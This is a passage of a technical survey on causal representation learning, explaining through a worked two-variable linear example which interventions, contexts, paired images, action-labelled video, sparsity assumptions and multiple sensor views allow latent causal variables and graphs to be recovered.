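$$\Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Theta_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1.25&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Theta_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

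An experiment on one variable replaces one square and leaves the rest unchanged. Between environments 0 and 1, the difference is the single square $0.75\,z_1^2$, so the matrix $\Theta_0 - \Theta_1$ has rank one. Between environments 0 and 2, the difference is $(z_2-z_1)^2 - z_2^2$, which involves two different squares and gives a matrix of rank two. Squires and colleagues prove that, for linear models in general, the rank is one if the experiment changed a variable with no causes and two if it changed a variable with causes, unless it changed only the size of that variable's noise.

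The learner can't see $Z$, but an invertible linear mixing function does not alter ranks. From the readings it can estimate these covariance matrices of $X$:

$$\Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix}17&10\\10&8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Inverting the first two and subtracting gives

$$\Sigma_0^{-1} - \Sigma_1^{-1} = \frac{1}{12}\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{12}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

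The matrix has rank one, so environment 1 changed a variable that has no causes. Projecting the instrument readings onto the direction $(2,-1)$ recovers that variable up to scale. Substituting the true mixing function confirms that $2X_1 - X_2 = 3Z_1$.

To recover the other variable, the learner uses the fact that environment 2 cut that variable off from its cause. It looks for a combination $aX_1 + bX_2$ that is uncorrelated with $2X_1 - X_2$ in that environment. Their covariance is $3a - 3b$, which is zero only when $a = b$. This gives $X_1 + X_2$, which equals $3Z_2$.

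The causal coefficient now follows from ordinary regression in environment 0. The two recovered variables have covariance 9, and the cause has variance 9, so the slope is 1. It is also 1 in environment 1, because that experiment did not change the mechanism of $Z_2$. Regressing the cause on the effect gives a slope of 0.5 in environment 0 and 0.8 in environment 1.

The learner cannot detect that both of its variables are three times too large. If it had used $X_1 - \tfrac12 X_2$, which equals $1.5Z_1$, the slope would have been 2. The arbitrary choice of units therefore affects the size of a coefficient but not the presence or direction of the arrow.

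Neither experiment is enough alone. With only environments 0 and 1, the unlinked model still fits if the experiment changed the variance of $U_1$. With only environments 0 and 2, the rank of two shows that an arrow exists, but not which variables it joins. The reading $X_2$ has variance 5 in both environments, so a model in which $X_2$ is the cause and the experiment leaves it unchanged also fits the data exactly. Squires and colleagues had preliminary computational evidence for this kind of ambiguity.

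### How many experiments a linear system needs

The general theorem of Squires and colleagues covers $d$ latent variables with linear, loop-free causal relations and a linear mixing function that produces at least $d$ readings. Given data from normal conditions and from one perfect intervention on each latent variable, the learner can recover the graph, the coefficients and the variables, up to order and scale.

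The proof also gives a procedure for recovering the variables. The learner starts with an environment whose difference matrix has rank one and records the corresponding direction. It then removes the directions found so far from the remaining difference matrices and looks for an environment with only one direction left. Repeating this yields the variables in causal order, with causes before their effects. Each recovered variable may still contain some of its ancestors (its causes, their causes and so on), which the learner can subtract using the perfect interventions.

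One experiment per variable is also necessary in the worst case. If an experimenter never intervenes on some variable, then in some systems of this kind two different models fit all the data. When researchers can record all $d$ causal variables directly, one fewer is enough, so they need at most $d-1$ experiments. With two recorded variables, for example, a single intervention determines the direction of the arrow between them.

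The theorem uses only variances and covariances. If the noise is not normal, the data contain further information, which might reduce the number of experiments needed. But a method that has to work for normal noise can't rely on that information.

In *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024) keep the mixing linear but drop the restriction on the causal relations, allowing any smooth mechanisms between the latent variables. They prove that one perfect intervention per variable again recovers everything up to order and scale.

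### Nonlinear mixing

Theorems that apply to images have to allow nonlinear mixing. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, assume that every reading is a polynomial in the latent variables. They make no assumption about the causal graph, which may contain loops, and almost none about the distribution of the latent variables. But they require a strict kind of perfect intervention, which holds a variable at one fixed value.

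Their argument has two steps. In the first, the learner trains an encoder that maps observations to latent variables and a polynomial decoder of the right degree that maps them back. Any such pair that reproduces the data exactly recovers the true variables up to linear mixing and a shift. For example, suppose there is one latent variable $z$ and the decoder has degree two. If the learned variable $\hat z$ were quadratic in $z$, then $\hat z^2$ would contain $z^4$, but the observations contain no power above $z^2$. So $\hat z$ must be linear in $z$.

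In the second step, the learner looks in each experimental dataset for a combination of its variables that never changes. If an experimenter holds $Z_2$ at 3 in the linked model, $X_1 + X_2$ equals 9 in every measurement, and the only other constant combinations of the readings are multiples of this sum. Finding this combination recovers the fixed variable up to scale and shift.

The theorem doesn't require an intervention. If someone selected existing photographs with the same background colour, the learner could recover background colour from them. But this selection would not show how changing the background affects anything else.

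The decoder is invertible only if the polynomial is rich enough. For a general cubic polynomial in ten latent variables, this condition requires at least 286 readings, although far fewer may suffice if the polynomial has few terms. If the mixing function is not a polynomial, Ahuja and colleagues can recover a variable only approximately, and only from experiments that fix it at many different values.

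*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) instead restricts the causal relations, which must be linear with normal noise, and allows any smooth invertible mixing function. Under these conditions, one perfect intervention on each variable is enough to recover the variables, the graph and the target of each intervention, up to order and scale.

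The worked example shows why this is possible. Suppose that a camera replaces the two instruments. For each photograph, the learner can estimate how much more likely it is in environment 0 than in environment 1. The logarithm of this ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)} = \log 2 - \tfrac38\, z_1^2$$

The mixing function cancels out of the formula because it stretches or squeezes probability in the same way in both environments. All photographs with the same ratio therefore have the same $z_1$, apart from its sign, however complicated the camera is. An experiment on a variable with causes gives a difference of two squares instead of a single square. Buchholz and colleagues use the shapes of the surfaces where the ratio is constant to recover the mixing function up to a linear map, and then apply the linear theorem of Squires and colleagues.

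They also show that recovery fails if the noise may have any distribution, if there are fewer experiments than variables, or if the experiments hold a variable at one exact value, the kind Ahuja and colleagues rely on. A dataset in which $Z_2$ is always 3 shows what the camera does only at that value. This is enough for a polynomial, which has the same coefficients everywhere, but an unrestricted function can behave differently elsewhere.

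### Score differences

The comparison of squares works only for normal distributions. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, replace it with one that applies to other distributions as well. The score of a distribution is the gradient of the logarithm of its density, so it has one component per variable, which states how quickly the log-density changes with that variable:

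$$s(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z) = \sum_i \nabla_z \log p(z_i \mid \text{causes of } z_i)$$

The sum has one term for each mechanism. An experiment on one variable changes one term, and that term involves only the variable and its direct causes. The score can therefore change only in those components. In the worked example,

$$s_0 - s_1 = (-0.75\,z_1,\; 0), \qquad s_0 - s_2 = (z_2 - z_1,\; z_1)$$

The experiment on $Z_1$ changes one component, and the experiment on $Z_2$ changes the components of $Z_2$ and its cause. If all experiments are perfect, this pattern is exact, so we can tell which arrows exist from which components change.

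The learner can estimate scores only for the observations, but it can convert their differences. If $g$ is a candidate mixing function and $J_g$ is its matrix of partial derivatives, then

$$s_Z(z) - s_Z'(z) = J_g(z)^{\top}\,\big[s_X(x) - s_X'(x)\big]$$

A change of variables adds a term to each score to account for how it stretches space, but this term is the same in both environments and cancels in the difference between the scores. The learner can therefore try many candidates for $g$ without estimating new scores each time, and look for the one under which the fewest score components change between environments.

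This rule excludes the rotated model. Between environments 0 and 1, the score of the readings always changes along the direction $(2,-1)$. The columns of the true mixing matrix, $(1,-1)$ and $(1,2)$, have dot products of 3 and 0 with this direction, so only one latent variable is affected. The columns of the rotated model have dot products of 2.12 and −2.12, so both variables would be affected.

Score differences also make it possible to predict the result of some new experiments without finding any latent variables, as Varici and colleagues show in their 2024 paper. Each experiment on a single variable changes a separate term of the sum, so the changes simply add up when an experimenter performs two of them together. For the worked example, this means that

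$$\Sigma_{\text{both}}^{-1} = \Sigma_1^{-1} + \Sigma_2^{-1} - \Sigma_0^{-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Sigma_{\text{both}} = \begin{pmatrix}5&-2\\-2&8\end{pmatrix}$$

This is the covariance of the readings when $Z_1$ has variance 4 and $Z_2$ is cut off with variance 1. The calculation used only the readings and the assumption that the two experiments changed different mechanisms. Predicting the combined effect of known experiments is one reason to want a causal model, but here the learner can do it without one. The learner would need a causal model to identify what the experiments acted on, or to predict the result of a new kind of experiment.

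### Arbitrary mechanisms and arbitrary mixing

Von Kügelgen and colleagues don't assume a parametric form for the mechanisms or the mixing function. They require two different perfect interventions on each of the $n$ latent variables, and assume the learner knows which two datasets belong together but not which variable they concern. An experimenter would know which datasets belong together if she ran the same procedure at two settings. Under these conditions, the learner can recover the graph as well as the variables, up to their order and a change of units, without any data from normal conditions.

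Two interventions on the same variable are more informative than one because the causes drop out of the comparison. In both environments, the variable $Z_i$ no longer depends on its causes, and every other mechanism is the same. The ratio of the two densities therefore depends on $Z_i$ alone:

$$\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)} = \frac{\tilde p(z_i)}{\tilde p'(z_i)}$$

Suppose the experimenter gives $Z_i$ a normal distribution with variance 1, and a mean of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The ratio of the first density to the second is then $e^{z_i - 1/2}$. A network that learns to tell which of the two environments a photograph came from is estimating this ratio, and the logarithm of the ratio is $z_i - 1/2$. With other distributions, the ratio would be a different function of $z_i$.

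The theorem requires this ratio to always increase or always decrease with $z_i$, so that each value of the ratio corresponds to one value of $z_i$. Changing the mean of a normal distribution meets this condition, but changing only its variance does not, because the ratio then has a turning point at the mean and takes the same value at points equally far on either side. To recover the graph, the theorem also assumes faithfulness, meaning that influences along different paths never cancel exactly.

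For two latent variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues show that data from normal conditions and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough to recover them. The learner does not know which variable each intervention targets, so a rival model might attribute to its second variable the experiment that changed the first, and still fit the data by blending the two variables. The theorem excludes such rivals with a genericity condition. Let $r$ be the density of $Z_2$ after the intervention on it, divided by its density given $Z_1$ under normal conditions. For some function $\varphi$, the average of $\varphi(r)$ must differ between normal conditions and the environment in which $Z_1$ was changed. The average of $r$ itself is 1 in both, so $\varphi$ must be nonlinear, such as the square. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that mechanisms chosen at random should generally satisfy the condition,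 and that a violation would require the mechanisms to be tuned to one another.

In 2024, Varici and colleagues weakened the conditions for larger systems. If data from normal conditions are available, the learner does not need to assume faithfulness or know which experiments share a target. Their algorithm provably recovers the variables if it has the exact scores and finds the best solution. Two interventions per variable is still a substantial requirement. A system with ten latent variables needs twenty successful experiments, each on a single variable that nobody has yet identified.

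The units remain arbitrary, so the learner can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention in physical terms. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that the strengths of the causal influences are still recoverable. They measure the strength of an arrow by how much the joint distribution would change if the arrow were removed and the effect received an independent copy of its cause. In the linked model this strength is half a bit, and it would be the same if $Z_1$ were measured in decibels.

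### Soft interventions

In linear systems, much less is recoverable if the interventions are soft, meaning that each variable still depends on its causes. Suppose the experimenter had only raised the variance of $U_2$ from 1 to 4 in environment 2. The unlinked model would fit all the data, because it contains the same variable $U_2$ and can change it in the same way. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if every experiment changes only the noise, any causal graph is compatible with the observations.

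Suppose instead that the experimenter had halved the effect, so that $Z_2 := 0.5Z_1 + U_2$. The difference matrix would have rank two, which would show that the intervened variable has a cause. But the learner could replace $Z_2$ with $Z_2 - 0.25Z_1$, which depends on $Z_1$ with a coefficient of 0.75 under normal conditions and 0.25 in the experiment, and the model would fit equally well. The same is true if the learner subtracts most other multiples of $Z_1$.

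A learner that wrongly assumed the intervention was perfect would mistake $Z_2 - 0.5Z_1$ for $Z_2$, because the experiment makes that combination independent of $Z_1$. Anyone who then tried to hold the learned variable fixed would have to move $Z_2$ whenever $Z_1$ moved.

With three variables, the graph becomes uncertain as well. Suppose that $A$ affects $B$, and that both affect $C$:

$$B := A + U_B, \qquad C := A + B + U_C$$

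A soft intervention halves both effects on $C$. If we define $B' = A + B$, then $C$ equals $B' + U_C$ under normal conditions and $0.5B' + U_C$ under the intervention, so $A$ no longer needs an arrow to $C$. A chain $A \to B' \to C$ therefore fits as well as the triangle does. In both graphs, $A$ comes before the middle variable, which comes before $C$. Squires and colleagues prove that one soft intervention per variable recovers this ancestor order in a linear system, as long as the interventions change more than the noise, and that nothing more is recoverable in general. Buchholz and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear mixing.

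Nonlinear causal relations help here, which is unusual in this subject. If $C$ depends on $A$ and $B$ in a sufficiently nonlinear way, changing $C$'s mechanism alters the score in more varied directions, and no choice of $B'$ can absorb them all. Varici and colleagues (2023) prove that one soft intervention per variable then recovers the whole graph if the mixing is linear. Mechanisms that are typical small neural networks meet their condition.

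The variables may still be blended, though less than in the linear case. Varici and colleagues call a variable *surrounded* by one of its direct causes if that cause also directly affects everything the variable directly affects. In the linked model, $Z_1$ surrounds $Z_2$, so the learned version of $Z_2$ may contain any amount of $Z_1$. In a chain $A \to B \to C$, nothing surrounds $B$, because $A$ doesn't directly affect $C$. But $B$ surrounds $C$, because $C$ affects nothing. The learner can therefore recover $A$ and $B$ up to scale, while its version of $C$ may contain some of $B$. If the relations were linear, its version of $B$ could also contain some of $A$, and its version of $C$ some of both. The ambiguity arises because any influence that passes through a surrounded variable could equally come directly from the variable that surrounds it.

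According to Varici and colleagues, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) showed that this is the best possible result for soft interventions, under some technical conditions. Jin and Syrgkanis also obtained a similar result for arbitrary mixing, using two soft interventions on each variable and assuming it is known which interventions form a pair.

Ahuja and colleagues instead use the range of values a variable can take. In their example, two balls are in a box and the position of the first limits where the second can be. An intervention that weakens this influence enough for the second ball to reach any part of the box gives the learner a recognisable signal, even if some influence remains. With polynomial mixing, the learner can then separate the variables into groups. Each learned variable may mix the variables in its group but contains nothing from outside it. If the intervention makes a variable's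 range independent of all the others, that variable is in a group of its own. These results require variables with a bounded range, so they don't cover normally distributed variables.

How much this matters depends on how often real interventions are perfect. Varici and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose latent variables are its joint angles. The angles physically possible for one joint may depend on the other joints, and in that case setting it to a random angle is a soft intervention rather than a perfect one.

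### Experiments that change several variables

A drug may act on several processes in a cell at once. Squires and colleagues do not expect every small molecule to be highly selective, and suggest filtering for those that are. They also describe a statistical test of whether the data fit the assumption that each experiment intervenes on only one variable.

The worked example shows what can go wrong without such a check. Suppose that the learner has only environment 0 and the combined experiment, in which $Z_1$ has variance 4 and $Z_2$ is cut off. The covariance matrices of the readings are

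$$\Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{\text{both}} = \begin{pmatrix}5&-2\\-2&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The variance of $X_1$ is 5 in both. A learner that assumed a single target could conclude that $X_1$ is an untouched causal variable and that the experiment cut another variable off from it. This model fits perfectly but is wrong about both variables. The learner could detect the mistake using environment 1, which identifies $2X_1 - X_2$ as a variable without causes, because the variance of that combination also changed in the combined experiment.

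Allowing for several targets does not solve the problem without further assumptions. If any number of mechanisms may have changed, a model with two unconnected variables also fits the same two matrices, with the variances multiplied by about 8.5 and 0.47. Such a model exists for any two covariance matrices, so a single comparison that allows any number of changes cannot show that there is an arrow.

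Some theorems do cover several targets. According to Varici and colleagues, Bing and colleagues (2024) have a result for experiments that fix several variables at once, which assumes linear mixing, a nonlinear causal model and certain sparsity conditions. Varici and colleagues also report that Jin and Syrgkanis found sufficient conditions for soft interventions with several targets, and they credit Ahuja and colleagues (2024) with work that aims only to separate the variables that changed from those that did not.

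Environments that nobody designed, such as different hospitals or seasons, are harder still, because any of the mechanisms may differ between them by any amount. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that data from many environments are not necessarily useful if the distributions can differ in arbitrary ways. The data are informative because of what stays the same across environments. Liu and colleagues (2022) studied normally distributed latent variables that are mixed nonlinearly and whose linear causal effects vary between environments. According to Squires and colleagues, Liu and colleagues' result requires a graph with no more arrows than variables and, if the environments are perfect interventions, twice as many interventions as variables.

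### Assumptions that are easy to overlook

The theorems make different assumptions about mechanisms and mixing, but they share some that get less attention, including that the experiments intervene on every latent variable. A variable that no experiment intervenes on may remain mixed with the others.

The learner also needs the number of latent variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that it is known. Squires and colleagues can infer it from the data, because ten instruments that record two latent variables without error give a covariance matrix of rank two. But if each instrument has its own independent noise, the rank is ten, and the learner first has to separate the noise from the signal.

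The mixing function must be invertible, meaning that each observation determines the values of all the latent variables. A photograph in which the kettle completely hides the cup does not determine where the cup is, so none of these theorems applies to the cup's position, however many interventions there are.

Finally, the mixing function must be the same in every environment. Suppose nothing happens to $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, but someone recalibrates the first instrument between two batches, so that its readings double. The difference between the inverse covariance matrices then has rank two. The learner would infer that an experiment had changed a latent variable that has a cause, and would treat $X_2$, whose variance has not changed, as that cause. Moving a camera between experiments could cause the same kind of error.

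The table lists these results. Unless noted otherwise, each result also uses data from normal conditions. "Units" covers any smooth one-to-one change of scale, not only multiplication by a constant.

| Result | Causal model | Mixing function | Interventions on each variable | What is recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
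| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft, changing more than noise | Ancestor order; variables blended with their ancestors |
| Varici and colleagues, 2024 | Any smooth mechanisms | Linear | One perfect | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
| Varici and colleagues, 2023 | Sufficiently nonlinear | Linear | One soft | Graph; variables blended with those that surround them |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any, loops allowed | Polynomial | One that fixes the value | Variables up to order, scale and shift |
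| Ahuja and colleagues | Any, with bounded range | Polynomial | One that frees the variable's range | Groups of variables, blended within each group |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear with normal noise | Any smooth function | One perfect, but not a fixed value | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear with normal noise | Any smooth function | One soft, changing more than noise | Ancestor order |
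| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any two variables, faithful and generic | Any smooth function | One perfect | Variables up to order and units; graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any, faithful | Any smooth function | Two perfect, in known pairs; no normal data needed | Variables up to order and units; graph |
| Varici and colleagues, 2024 | Any smooth mechanisms | Any smooth function | Two perfect, pairs unknown | Variables up to order and units; graph |
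| Every result above | Number of variables known, or readable from noise-free data | Invertible, and the same in every environment | Each experiment changes one variable | Only what the experiments reach |

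## What can replace deliberate interventions?

The theorems on interventions assume that somebody has run an experiment on each latent variable. The designers of a kitchen robot can't plan such experiments because they don't yet know what the variables are. But kitchen images usually come with other information. Photographs carry dates, video frames come in order, a robot can log its own movements, and a microphone may run beside the camera. Several theorems show how much a learner can recover from such records.

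### A recorded context

The simplest addition is a second quantity $u$ that comes with every observation, such as a class label or the hour of the day. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem et al.) uses it to build an identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE). In this model, $u$ may change the distribution of each latent variable but not the mixing function, and the latent variables are independent given $u$.

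Suppose that there are two latent variables with mean 0, and that the context changes only their variances. As in comparisons between experiments, the mixing function cancels out when the learner compares how likely a photograph is in context $u$ and in context 0, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid u)}{p(x \mid 0)} = c_u + a_u z_1^2 + b_u z_2^2$$

The coefficients $a_u$ and $b_u$ depend on how much the context changed each variance. If the variances are 1 and 1 in context 0, 4 and 1 in context 1, and 1 and 4 in context 2, comparing contexts 1 and 2 with context 0 gives $\tfrac38 z_1^2$ and $\tfrac38 z_2^2$, apart from constants. Each new context adds one equation in the two unknowns $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$, so the learner needs three contexts to get two equations. The equations must also be independent. If both variances rose together, from 1 to 4 to 9, every comparison would give only a multiple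 of $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, which doesn't change when a rival model rotates the variables.

With $n$ latent variables and contexts that can change $k$ features of each variable's distribution, the general theorem requires $nk+1$ contexts that differ in suitably varied ways. For ten variables whose means and variances both change, that is 21 contexts. These contexts determine the features up to a linear blend. Two further theorems usually remove the blend, so the learner recovers the variables up to order and a change of units.

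The exception is normal variables when only their means shift. Suppose the means are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in three contexts. If we rotate the variables by 45 degrees, their means become $(0,0)$, $(0.71,-0.71)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$. The rotated variables are still independent in every context, so they fit the data just as well as the originals.

The main difference from training an ordinary variational autoencoder is that the network learns a separate latent distribution for each context. In simulations with five latent variables and 40 contexts, the learned variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three kinds of autoencoder that did not use the context failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also published a proof for discrete observations, but they later found an error in it and withdrew the claim. Their simulations still suggest that recovery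 is possible for discrete observations too.

For causal purposes, iVAE's main limitation is its assumption that the latent variables are independent within each context. If contexts changed the variances of $U_1$ and $U_2$ in the linked model, iVAE would return those noise terms and absorb the arrow into the mixing function, as ICA does. This matters less when researchers can record the causal variables directly. Khemakhem and colleagues applied iVAE to brain scans of the hippocampus, recovered the noise terms, and tested which regions' activity depended on which noise terms. A cause is independent of its effect's noise, so these tests give the direction of the arrows. The resulting graph had two connections that anatomy rules out, and both corresponded to indirect effects.

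Some contexts, such as the hour or the season, occur naturally, and people supply others by labelling data. The mixing function has to stay the same across contexts, so if the light in the kitchen changes with the hour, lighting has to be one of the latent variables.

### Before and after a change

Two photographs of the same scene, taken before and after something changed, show what stayed the same. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) study pairs in which some latent variables have changed and others have not, with no record of which ones changed.

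Such pairs rule out the rotated model. If $U_1$ goes from 1 to −0.4 while $U_2$ stays at 0.5, then $W_1$ goes from 1.06 to 0.07 and $W_2$ from −0.35 to 0.64. Changing only one true variable always changes both rotated variables, so the rotated model can't explain these pairs as a change in only one of its own variables.

With enough pairs, the learner recovers the variables up to order and units, for any smooth invertible mixing function. The theorem assumes that the variables are independent and that a known, fixed number of them change in each pair. For each variable, there must also be two pairs whose unchanged variables have only that one in common. For example, if one pair preserves position and colour and another preserves position and lighting, together they isolate position.

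This last condition is hard to meet in large systems. If one of ten variables changes each time, any two sets of unchanged variables have at least eight in common. Two sets can isolate a single variable only if about half of the variables change at once. Intersecting more than two sets could isolate a variable with smaller changes, but the theorem's condition covers only two.

In practice, the learner doesn't know how many variables changed between the two images. The method of Locatello and colleagues encodes both images, measures the gap between the two encodings for each learned variable, and sets a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest gaps. With gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 4, the threshold is 2.05, so the method treats the first two variables as unchanged. It replaces the two encodings of each unchanged variable with their average before it rebuilds the images, so these variables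 can't carry information about how the images differ. Locatello and colleagues report that, across more than 15,000 models on five datasets, pairs were enough to learn disentangled representations reliably, without using the true factors to select good models.

Assuming independent variables excludes the case that matters most for a causal model, where changing one variable affects others. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) allows any causal graph without loops. Each pair consists of observations of a system before and after a perfect intervention on at most one variable, chosen at random, while the noise terms of all the other variables stay the same. The learner is given neither the target nor the graph.

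In the linked model, an intervention on $Z_2$ leaves $Z_1$ unchanged, so $2X_1 - X_2$, which equals $3Z_1$, is the same in both sets of readings. An intervention on $Z_1$ also changes $Z_2$ but not $U_2$, so $2X_2 - X_1$, which equals $3U_2$, stays the same. The learner can therefore sort the pairs into two groups without labels by checking which combination stayed constant.

The learner now has $Z_1$ and $U_2$, the variables of the unlinked model. It can get from $U_2$ to $Z_2$ because a perfect intervention sets a value that is independent of the old scene. In the pairs where $Z_1$ stayed constant, the new value of $2X_2 - X_1$ still depends on $Z_1$. The new value of $X_1 + X_2$, which equals $3Z_2$, doesn't depend on anything in the first set of readings, so it is the right second variable. It also changes whenever $Z_1$ does, which reveals the arrow from $Z_1$ to $Z_2$.

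Brehmer and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of variables and any smooth invertible mixing function. The data must include interventions on every variable, influences must not cancel out, and each mechanism must be smooth and invertible, so that a variable and its causes determine its noise term. The learner then recovers the graph and the variables, up to the variables' order and units. One perfect intervention per variable is enough, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues' general theorem for unpaired data requires two.

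Training is harder than one would expect from the theorem, because the learner needs the variables to find the graph and vice versa. Brehmer and colleagues found that a network that learns an explicit graph could get stuck on a wrong one. Their alternative encodes each image as noise terms. After an intervention, the target variable's noise term is the value that would have produced its new state under the usual mechanism. An intervention changes only one noise term, even if it changes many causal variables, so the network can detect the target easily. They extract the graph after training.

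Pairs of observations can come from video of a scene in which only a few things change at a time, or of a person moving objects. But real pairs only approximately fit the theory, which assumes that most variables keep exactly the same values. Between two frames, for example, steam drifts and a kettle cools, so few variables stay exactly the same.

### Video of an agent that acts

With video, variables can change between frames as long as they change in their usual way. Lippe and colleagues use this in CITRIS (2022) and BISCUIT (2023). *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) discusses both, along with other methods for time sequences. Besides the frames, somebody has to record what the agent did at each step. Brehmer and colleagues describe the earlier approach as learning from labelled interventions.

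Suppose that a kettle normally cools by 2 degrees between frames. When the robot presses the switch, it warms by 5 degrees instead. The cup's position meanwhile develops as it would have done anyway. If $A$ is the set of variables that the action $a$ doesn't touch, then

$$p(z_t^A \mid z_{t-1}, a) = p(z_t^A \mid z_{t-1})$$

The learner looks for variables that depend on the previous frame in the same way with and without the action. This recovers, as a group, the variables the action does not touch. They may still be mixed with one another, but not with the variables it touches. If different actions touch different variables, the learner can combine these groups to isolate smaller ones, and sometimes single variables. According to Yao and colleagues, the learner can also recover the touched variables if no variable affects another within the same frame.

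Whether an effect occurs within a frame depends on the frame rate. If the robot opens a tap, and the sink fills and overflows before the next frame, the action seems to have affected the sink and the floor directly. Lippe and colleagues also studied effects within a frame in a separate 2022 paper, and could recover the variables only if the actions cut these immediate links.

The agent supplies this signal itself, which suits a robot that has to learn a world model while it works. But the signal provides information only about things the agent can affect. The same recordings could also train an ordinary network to predict the next frame from the current frame and the action, without constraining its internal variables.

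### Sparse influence

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, use the assumption that each action and each past variable directly affects only a few variables. Their introductory example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, in which the learner sees only the images and the robot's actions. As an illustration, let the three horizontal positions develop as follows, where the noise terms $\nu$ are independent, normal and equally large:

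$$T_{t+1} = 0.5\,T_t + \nu_1, \qquad R_{t+1} = R_t + a_t + \nu_2, \qquad B_{t+1} = 0.9\,B_t + 0.1\,R_t + \nu_3$$

The tree sways and returns, the action moves the robot, and the robot's position affects the ball. This model has five of twelve possible arrows: one from the action to the robot, one from each object to its own next position, and one from the robot to the ball.

If the blends $(T+R)/\sqrt2$ and $(T-R)/\sqrt2$ replace $T$ and $R$, the model predicts the images equally well. The noise terms also stay independent, because rotating independent normal variables of equal variance keeps them independent. But the action now affects both blends, each blend affects both blends in the next frame, and both affect the ball. Including the ball's effect on itself, there are nine arrows. A learner that penalizes extra arrows would choose the true variables.

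To implement this preference, Lachapelle and colleagues give each possible arrow a switch that the network learns to turn on or off. The 2022 version of their method used a sparsity penalty, which charges a price $\lambda$ for each arrow in the graph $G$. The 2026 version sets a limit $K$ on the number of arrows instead:

$$\max\;\big[\mathrm{fit} - \lambda\,|G|\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max\;\mathrm{fit} \;\text{ subject to }\; |G| \le K$$

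If $\lambda$ is too low, the network can keep the blended variables, and if it is too high, the network may drop a real but weak arrow, such as the one from the robot to the ball. Lachapelle and colleagues report that the limit makes training behave better and is easier to tune, because its meaning is clearer than that of $\lambda$.

Sparsity does not always separate every variable. If the learner counted only the arrows from the action, it could replace the tree and the ball with two blends of them, since the action directly affects neither. The earlier theory avoided such cases by requiring a suitable graph, and it also required the latent distributions to belong to the exponential family. The main results of the 2026 theory need neither requirement, but their guarantee is weaker. Some variables may stay blended, though the theory predicts which ones from the true graph. If the graph meets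 the earlier requirement for graphs, the learner still recovers every variable up to order and units.

The theory also covers experiments that each change several unknown variables, a case that many theorems on separate experiments exclude. It still requires that no latent variable affects another within the same time step, and that the actions or the past influence the variables in sufficiently varied ways.

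The actions come from the agent and the order of events from nature, but sparsity is an assumption that people make. If every variable influenced every other, blending the variables would add no causal arrows, so counting arrows could not recover the true variables.

### Several views of one scene

A robot may have a camera, a microphone and a heat sensor that record the same kitchen at the same moment. Each sensor's recording depends on only some of the latent variables, through its own mixing function. The training data must show which recordings belong together, but it doesn't need to include any actions or changes over time.

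According to Yao and colleagues, most methods for this case train a separate network for each sensor and require part of the networks' outputs to agree whenever the sensors recorded the same moment. Networks that always output zero would agree perfectly, so the methods also require the outputs to keep as much information as possible about the recordings. Together, these requirements recover the variables that the sensors share as a group, with nothing else mixed in.

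Suppose the camera and the heat sensor both depend on the kettle's temperature and the cup's position, while the microphone picks up the kettle and the radio. Comparing the camera with the heat sensor recovers the kettle and the cup as a blended pair. Comparing the camera with the microphone isolates the kettle, because it is the only thing they share. Isolating the cup this way would require another sensor that depends on the cup but not the kettle. Alternatively, if the cup and the kettle are independent, the learner can recover the cup as what remains of the pair after finding the kettle.

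The person who installs the sensors supplies this signal, and the choice of sensors determines which groups the learner can find. Each sensor can have its own mixing function, whereas interventional data require the same camera in the same place throughout. But the variables that affect a sensor must still be recoverable from its readings, so a kettle that hides the cup remains a problem.

### One principle behind many theorems

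Yao and colleagues argue that most of these results share a principle that is not specifically causal. Each method has some data, such as two images or two environments, in which a known property of certain latent variables stays the same. The learner finds variables that preserve this property. If $A$ is a group of variables and $\iota$ denotes the property, the learned variables must satisfy

$$\iota\big(\hat z_A^{(k)}\big) = \iota\big(\hat z_A^{(k')}\big)$$

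for any two data sources $k$ and $k'$ that share the property. They must also contain all the information about the group. Yao and colleagues prove that, under a further condition, this recovers each such group, though variables within a group may be blended. They list 30 earlier results as special cases, including some of the theorems on separate experiments. In those experiments, the property is usually a distribution or a score that the experiment leaves unchanged.

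The table shows what stays the same for each signal. The first row is an exception because the framework of Yao and colleagues doesn't directly cover the line of proofs that iVAE comes from.

| Signal | What somebody must record | What stays the same | What is recovered | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A label or time with each observation | The mixing function, and independence within contexts | Variables up to order and units | Nature, or people who label data |
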